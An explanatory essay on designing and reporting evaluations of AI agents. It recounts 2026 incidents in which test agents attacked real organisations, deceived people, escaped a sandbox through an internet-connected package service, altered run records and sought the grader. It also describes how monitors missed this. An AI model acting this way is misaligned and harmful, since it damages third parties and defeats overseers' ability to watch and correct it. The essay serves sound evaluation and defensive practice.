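An agent that reaches a result by an unexpected route isn't always cheating. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem from tau²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed the test as written, but the user got a better solution.

Evaluators can ask whether the action would have been useful if nobody had been grading. The traveller would still have wanted the better booking, whereas code containing a test's expected answer has no use outside the test. By this standard the success criterion was at fault, because open systems can reach a good end state by many paths and the criterion excluded one of them.

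That does not settle every such case, because a loophole that helps one party may harm another. Suppose the shop refuses refunds after 30 days but allows exchanges at any time, and each exchange starts a new 30-day refund period. A customer has a 60-day-old kettle, and the agent suggests exchanging it and then returning the new one. The customer gets the money and the agent breaks no rule, but the owner may be angry. If the claim being tested is that the agent follows the written policy, the agent has passed. If the owner also expects it to close gaps in the policy, its instructions should include that.

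Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, and says that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict. So the criterion is wrong if it penalises something the instructions allow, but an agent that breaks a stated limit is at fault even if the customer benefits. A person has to read the failed runs to tell which has happened. If the evaluator then changes the criterion, they need to regrade every agent's runs, because regrading only the run that attracted attention would favour the agent that produced it.

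### How tests reached real organisations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or companies. In such a test, the agent's task is to break into a simulated network, so an agent that gets out of the simulation is still under an instruction to attack. To measure what the models could do, all three organisations had also switched off or reduced the safeguards used in the public versions.

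The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

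Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope, although AISI saw the behaviour in runs without that fault too.

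The agents in AISI's test used access they were meant to have, so no barrier failed. AISI had expected the agents to leave real people alone but had not told them to, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

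Six in 141,006 is not a rate of misbehaviour, because runs in which the agent never came across the open connection don't show what it would have done there. The count was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as part of the simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.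 Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but had assumed the target was in scope. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The false statement in the prompt probably contributed to the incidents, but it doesn't fully explain them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past OpenAI's block on internet access in July. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages to the test machines and was itself connected to the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face.

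In this case, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They also found that agents had altered parts of some run records. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so this activity could not have improved their scores. Keeping the grader out of reach is therefore not enough if a wrong guess about how it works can lead an agent to look for it elsewhere.

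| | UK AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Allowed on purpose | Left open by mistake | Blocked, but the isolation failed |
| Evaluators' assumption | Agents would not use it against real people | The machines were offline | Agents could reach only an internal service |
| How the evaluators found out | An alert about unusual traffic | A search of old runs | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
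| Check most likely to have helped | Stated limits and live monitoring | A connection test before the run | Attempts to break out, and live monitoring |

These incidents involved models in particular test conditions, not the products that customers use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. This is the company's own figure, but it is consistent with wider evidence that behaviour depends on the whole agent.

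### Checking the boundary from inside

According to both Anthropic's plan and its prompt, the machines were offline, so someone had to try the connection to find the mistake; comparing the two documents would not have revealed it. In the shop, a short program on the test machine could try to open an outside website, log in to the live payment service, read the answer file and read files from an earlier run. All four attempts should fail. The program should also make one request that should succeed, such as reading a copied order, because a broken program would also report that everything was blocked.

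Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who work with its unreleased models under reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model. Before the real runs, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the *sandbox* (the sealed-off computing environment) and then try to escape, telling it to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise this test, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

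Such trials can't prove that a sandbox is safe. OpenAI had tested its sandbox too. If 300 trial runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent per run, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At that rate, an evaluation with 2,000 runs would contain about 20 escapes. The evaluator should therefore also trace what each permitted connection can reach. A service that can reach the internet may extend the actual boundary to the internet, even if the agent has permission to use that service only for downloads.

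### Stating the scope and checking that tasks are possible

Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, while a false claim gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

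Agents are more likely to go out of scope when the task is impossible. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. In the fourth incident at Anthropic, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) reports that the model tried eight times to exit the task, could not, and then looked for other ways to finish.

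The evaluator should write a reference solution for each task to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. Anthropic's engineers note that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. An agent can also make a solvable task impossible partway through, so it needs a way to report that it is stuck and end the run. In the shop example, it could hand the request to a staff member.

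### Recording effects and stopping runs

A record of the agent's messages and reasoning is not enough to find effects outside the test. The records at OpenAI were altered, and Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read runs afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A log of network traffic, kept on a machine the agent can't reach, does not depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Unusual traffic also alerted AISI. The shop should ask its payment provider to confirm that the list of live transactions during the test is empty.

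An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's default is now that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had not been running them on this evaluation. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

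A program that can send hundreds of requests a minute can send thousands in thirty minutes. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The shop could automatically end any run that contacts an address not on its list, and name one person who may allow a restart. If this wrongly stops one run in a thousand, a test of 2,000 runs loses about two. The evaluator should report stopped runs separately, because dropping them distorts the score in the same way as dropping runs where the agent cheated.

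### Finding affected runs afterwards

When an evaluator learns that one run had an open connection, it needs to find out which others did. Anthropic rushed its first search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. That search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs and missed a set that had also been online. The company discovered these runs in August while gathering records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of all kinds. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude examined more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

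Good configuration records would greatly narrow such a search. For each run, the evaluator can store the date, the versions of the model, harness and test machine, the exact prompt, the passwords available to the agent, the network rules and the active monitors. The record must also include the result of the connection test from inside the machine, because the test plan alone would have listed every one of Anthropic's affected runs as offline.

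Records do not replace live monitoring. The Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident took about seven months to come to light. METR (2026) wrote in a security update at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This result is provisional, since Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. METR has promised more detail.

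### What strict isolation may hide

Some behaviour may appear only when an agent has access to the real world. AISI allowed internet access because human attackers have it, and a sealed test might never have revealed that agents would try to deceive strangers. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. An agent may also behave differently if it concludes that its environment isn't real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

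Sealed tests can still reveal a good deal if the evaluator builds the right one. In a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic had never before run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution in scope, so the gap was in its choice of tests rather than in the isolation. However, Anthropic thought of this test only after learning from the real incidents what to look for.

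Open access doesn't give a clear answer either. AISI still cannot be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real, though the realism of the test should have clarified this. An open test also burdens people who get nothing from it and had no chance to refuse.

An evaluator can instead add realism in stages, with people who have agreed to take part. For the refund shop, the stages might be:

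1. The agent works on sealed copies. One of them is a decoy that looks like another company's payment service but belongs to the evaluator.
2. The agent can read a short list of live pages whose owners have agreed, through a connection that blocks everything else.
3. The agent makes real payments of one euro between accounts of staff who have volunteered, with the payment provider's consent.
4. The agent serves a small number of customers who have agreed to deal with an agent under test, while staff watch and can stop it.

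The shop moves to the next stage only if the agent has left the decoy alone and stayed in scope so far. AISI and Anthropic are taking similar steps. AISI now requires a positive reason for internet access and is building finer controls over what agents can reach. Before any test of its unreleased models that needs the internet, Anthropic will work out with the evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

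A volunteer's consent doesn't cover other people the test affects. For example, fraud staff at the volunteer's bank might spend an afternoon investigating a strange series of one-euro payments unless the shop had warned them. The decoy has a limit too, since an agent may leave it alone only because it recognises it as a decoy.

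## A worked boundary specification and how to report it

The owner of the refund shop has to decide whether the agent should take over all refund requests, which staff now handle. An evaluator could test the agent on single decisions, whole conversations or several weeks of work, and in this example each test would lead the owner to a different choice. Every number about the shop in this section is invented.

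### The claim and the three tests

The claim is that the agent will cost the shop less than staff do over its first four weeks. Staff cost 5 euros per request and the agent costs 10 cents. When the agent fails, a staff member has to work out what it did and correct it, which costs 13 euros. A *wrongful refund*, one the shop did not owe, costs 80 euros on average, and nobody corrects it because the customer doesn't complain.

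Since the claim is about money, the system under test consists of the model, the harness, the notes file and the two tools. The order records, the payment service behind the payment tool and the customers are part of the environment. The shop knows the right outcome of 500 past requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each request takes ten steps, where a step is one message or one tool call.

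| | Decision test | Episode test | Four-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,000 single steps, two from each request | 500 episodes, one for each request | Ten separate streams of 1,000 requests, 250 a week |
| Parts of the system it runs | Model and harness | Model, harness and tools | Model, harness, tools and notes file |
| Order records and payment service | Recorded answers | Working copy, with false failures at the usual rate | Same as the episode test |
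| Customers | Recorded messages | A language model that replies to the agent | The same, but one request in five comes from a customer who remembers the last one |
| Loops it runs | None | The agent's own text, the order records and the customer's replies | Those three, the notes, and what each customer learns |
| Loops it cuts | All | The notes, and what customers learn | What customers tell one another, and anything slower than four weeks |
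| Starting state | A correct history up to that step | Saved records and an empty notes file, restored before each episode | The same, but restored only before each stream |
| Stop rule | After one step | After ten steps, or when the agent hands over to staff | After four simulated weeks |

The streams reuse the 500 requests with new names, products and amounts. All three tests use a recording of the refund policy and a stub for the bank's fraud filter, and none covers the collection of returned goods.

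In the decision test, a step is right if two staff members independently accept it. In the other tests, a program compares the final balance with the amount due, which it reads from a machine the agent can't reach. The agent completes a request if the customer ends up with the exact amount due and no staff member has to help. The program separately records whether the agent opened other customers' orders.

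The agent may change the copied records and, in the four-week test, the notes file. Its only outside connection is to the model provider. If it tries to reach any other address, the run stops and the evaluator reports it separately.

### What each result supports

**Decision test.** The agent gets 980 of the 1,000 steps right.

- Supported: "Given a correct history, the agent chose an acceptable next step 98 per cent of the time."
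- Not supported: "The agent will complete 82 per cent of requests."

The 82 per cent assumes that the ten steps are independent. Even if they are, the estimate is rough, because a small error in the 98 per cent per-step rate grows over ten steps. If that rate was measured on 1,000 steps, the data are compatible with a ten-step rate anywhere from about 73 to 88 per cent.

**Episode test.** The system completes 350 of the 500 requests, or 70 per cent. Another 145 need staff, and five end in wrongful refunds.

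- Supported: "With simulated customers and an empty notes file, the system completed 70 per cent of 500 past requests."
- Not supported: "The system will complete 70 per cent of next month's requests."

The gap between 82 and 70 per cent is probably too large to be chance. Errors that cause further errors can't explain it, because an episode fails at its first lasting error, and if the agent repaired some of its errors, it would complete more than 82 per cent. The steps must therefore have been harder than the recorded ones, with an error rate of about 3.5 per cent instead of 2. The payment service's false failures and the simulated customers' vague answers may be two of the reasons.

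In the four-week test, wrongful refunds rise from 25 of 2,500 requests (1 per cent) in the first week to 75 of 2,500 (3 per cent) in the fourth.

- Supported: "With notes kept and some simulated customers returning, wrongful refunds rose from 1 to 3 per cent in four weeks."
- Not supported: "The notes file caused the rise" or "Wrongful refunds will level off at 3 per cent."

Requests in the same stream share a notes file, so the evaluator compares whole streams. The rate rose in nine of the ten streams. If rises and falls were equally likely, the rate would rise in nine or more streams only about 1 per cent of the time.

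### How the decision changes

For every hundred requests, the costs in euros are:

| | Predicted from the decision test | Episode test | Four-week test, last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 82 | 70 | 68 |
| Requests that staff must put right | 18 | 29 | 29 |
| Wrongful refunds | Not measured | 1 | 3 |
| Cost with the agent | 244 | 467 | 627 |
| Compared with staff (500) | Saves 256 | Saves 33 | Loses 127 |

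With only the decision test, the owner would hand over all requests at once. The predicted saving leaves out wrongful refunds because a test of single steps can't show how many failures lead to them.

The episode test does not settle the decision. The true completion rate could be as low as 66 per cent, in which case the shop would lose 19 euros per hundred requests. A small trial with staff watching would make more sense than a full handover.

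The owner should not deploy the agent in this form. Wrongful refunds averaged 1.9 per cent over the four-week test, and the shop breaks even at about 1.4 per cent. At the average rate, the saving becomes a loss of 39 euros per hundred requests, and the loss is growing.

### Finding the loop responsible

The four-week test runs two loops that the episode test cuts, one through the notes file and one through what customers learn. To find out which matters, the evaluator starts with both cut, restores each one alone, and then runs both together. The rates of wrongful refunds in the last week are:

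| | Every customer is new | Some customers return |
|---|---|---|
| Notes erased before each request | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Notes kept | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Restoring the notes alone adds 0.6 points, and restoring the returning customers alone adds 0.2. If the effects added up, restoring both loops would give 1.8 per cent. The actual figure is 3.0, so 1.2 points seem to come from the combination. Perhaps the agent writes down that generosity ends complaints, and customers who got money by threatening a bad review come back and try again. The margin of error on those 1.2 points is about 1 point even if all requests are independent, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

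The evidence for a remedy is better. Erasing the notes while customers still return lowers the rate from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent, a difference well beyond what chance would explain. The shop can't stop customers from returning, but it can erase the notes, which would save about 17 euros per hundred requests. The next thing to work on is therefore the 29 requests that staff have to correct.

Restoring one loop at a time would have missed most of this problem. The evaluator should therefore also start from the full test and cut one loop at a time. With five loops, the two approaches together take 12 versions of the test (one with no loops, one with all five, five with one loop restored and five with one loop cut), compared with 32 for every combination.

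The evaluator can examine the gap between 82 and 70 per cent in a similar way. If the episode test score rises from 70 to 78 per cent with a payment service that never reports a false failure, false failures account for about 8 of the 12 points.

### A one-page reporting form

Most of the form comes straight from the specification. The rest records what happened during the test.

| Field | What to write |
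|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence the result should support, and the decision that depends on it |
| Roles | Who provides the model, who provides the system and who deploys it |
| System under test | Each part, with its exact version, settings and limits |
| Environment | Each outside part, and whether it was live, copied, recorded, simulated or a stub |
| Left out | Known outside influences that the test did not include, and any evidence that they don't matter |
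| Loops | Which ones ran, which ones the test cut, and how long the test lasted |
| Starting state | What each run began with, and what the evaluator reset between runs |
| Stop rule | What ended a run |
| Grader | What it compared, where it kept the answers and who checked it |
| Permitted effects | What the agent was allowed to change, the result of the connection test, and anyone outside who was affected |
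| Changes during the test | Any change to the prompts, tools, permissions or memory, and who or what made it |
| Runs | How many there were, which ones shared memory, and how many were stopped, discarded or caught cheating |
| Result | The figures with their margins of error, the cost, and how serious the failures were |
| Conclusion | One sentence the result supports and one it does not |

### How the form compares with other proposals

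In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a *Harness Card* with seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Each layer has minimum fields, such as the format of error messages, the rule for shortening long histories and the points where a person must approve an action. The card is meant to disclose harnesses, not to standardize them. They say an evaluator comparing models may either use one disclosed harness for all of them or vary the harness too, which requires testing at least two models in each of two meaningfully different harnesses.

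The card covers the harness in far more detail than the one-page form, so an evaluator could attach it to the form. But it includes little about the world around the harness. The shop could submit nearly the same card for the episode test and the four-week test, with a different entry for persistent memory. A reader could not tell from the cards that customers returned in only one of the tests.

In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) address harnesses that change. They divide the harness into eight components and propose recording what the developer released, what may change, what was in place when a run began, what changed during the run, and what was in place at the end. In their example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write permission, and then switches off the approval that governed the tool. Each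 step may look minor, but together they remove most of the control over the agent.

Gertler and colleagues want the record of changes kept where the agent can't edit it and checked against independent observations. Their example entry for Claude Code, compiled from public documentation, lists none of the three run-level records as something the product produces by itself. They define a material change as one that alters a component's configuration, the paired model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. A new line in the refund agent's notes arguably alters only the contents of its memory, not its configuration, so the record of changes could stay empty for four weeks while wrongful refunds tripled. The form therefore lists memory among the changes to report.

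The minimum standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is closer to the form. It includes the environment's reset conditions, network access and credentials, and whether the test affected other people. It also separates attempts, technically completed actions, policy-compliant actions, and externally verified outcomes. In the episode test, for example, the agent might report success in 430 of the 500 episodes when the order records confirm only 350.

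None of the three proposals has a field for the loops that a test cut or for the claim that the result should support. Official guidance does start with the claim. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude. However, it does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other sources for these, including a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST.

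NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers both language models and agent systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. The practices are voluntary and apply to automated benchmarks, so an evaluator running a trial with real customers would need other guidance.

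### What published reports leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked for missing information in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5 per cent of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agents, the fields for the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits were always empty.

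For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside party had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outside parties filled in 16.6 per cent on average. For 98.2 per cent of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely check a developer's figure against somebody else's.

These numbers describe entries in a database that gathers results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors. A setting may be missing because the developer never published it or because it wasn't entered in the database. When a field is empty for every agent result, there is some reason to suspect the second explanation. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. Either way, people who consult such a database can't find the missing settings there.

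A new form won't fix this by itself. Reuel and colleagues note that people have historically not adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, and that it duplicates work. Software can fill in the versions, limits and starting state from the configuration, but a person still has to write the claim and the conclusion, which take only a few sentences.

Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues reply that a public record need not include source code or private prompts, as long as authorised reviewers can obtain them. The shop could likewise report that its prompt stayed the same throughout the test without publishing the prompt.

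### Why the reader's legal role matters

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model's provider is responsible for the model, and the system's provider has different duties. The system's deployer, the organisation that uses it, has its own duties, though one company can be both the system's provider and its deployer.

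If the shop builds its own agent on a model it pays to use, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the system. If it buys a finished agent, it is usually only the deployer. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports the Commission's view that agents can qualify as AI systems because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface.

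The evaluation duties differ too. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk *systems* to have a quality management system. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) read this as an implicit demand for repeatable evaluation, and observe that in both cases the Act leaves the technical content of evaluation largely open.

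The shop therefore can't use a developer's evaluation under Article 55 to find out how often its agent pays wrongful refunds, or use its own 70 per cent to judge whether the model poses a systemic risk. The two subjects still overlap, because the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* treats a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

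An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The law firm Arthur Cox lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the areas for these systems. An agent that refunds kettles probably falls outside them. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit, it might count as high-risk, because that category includes credit assessment. The shop would then need the technical documentation and automatic logs that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and the reporting form would cover only part of that.

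The refund agent's provider probably already has to design it to tell people when they are dealing directly with AI. Article 50 places this duty on providers, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI providers face new EU transparency rules* (2026). The European Commission (2026) confirmed in its guidelines that the article's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models but does apply to some systems built on them, such as chatbots.

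The notice appears in the shop's chat window, so no test of the model alone can show whether the shop complies. None of the three tests above includes that window. To support a claim about compliance, the evaluator would have to add the window to the system under test and check that every customer sees the notice.
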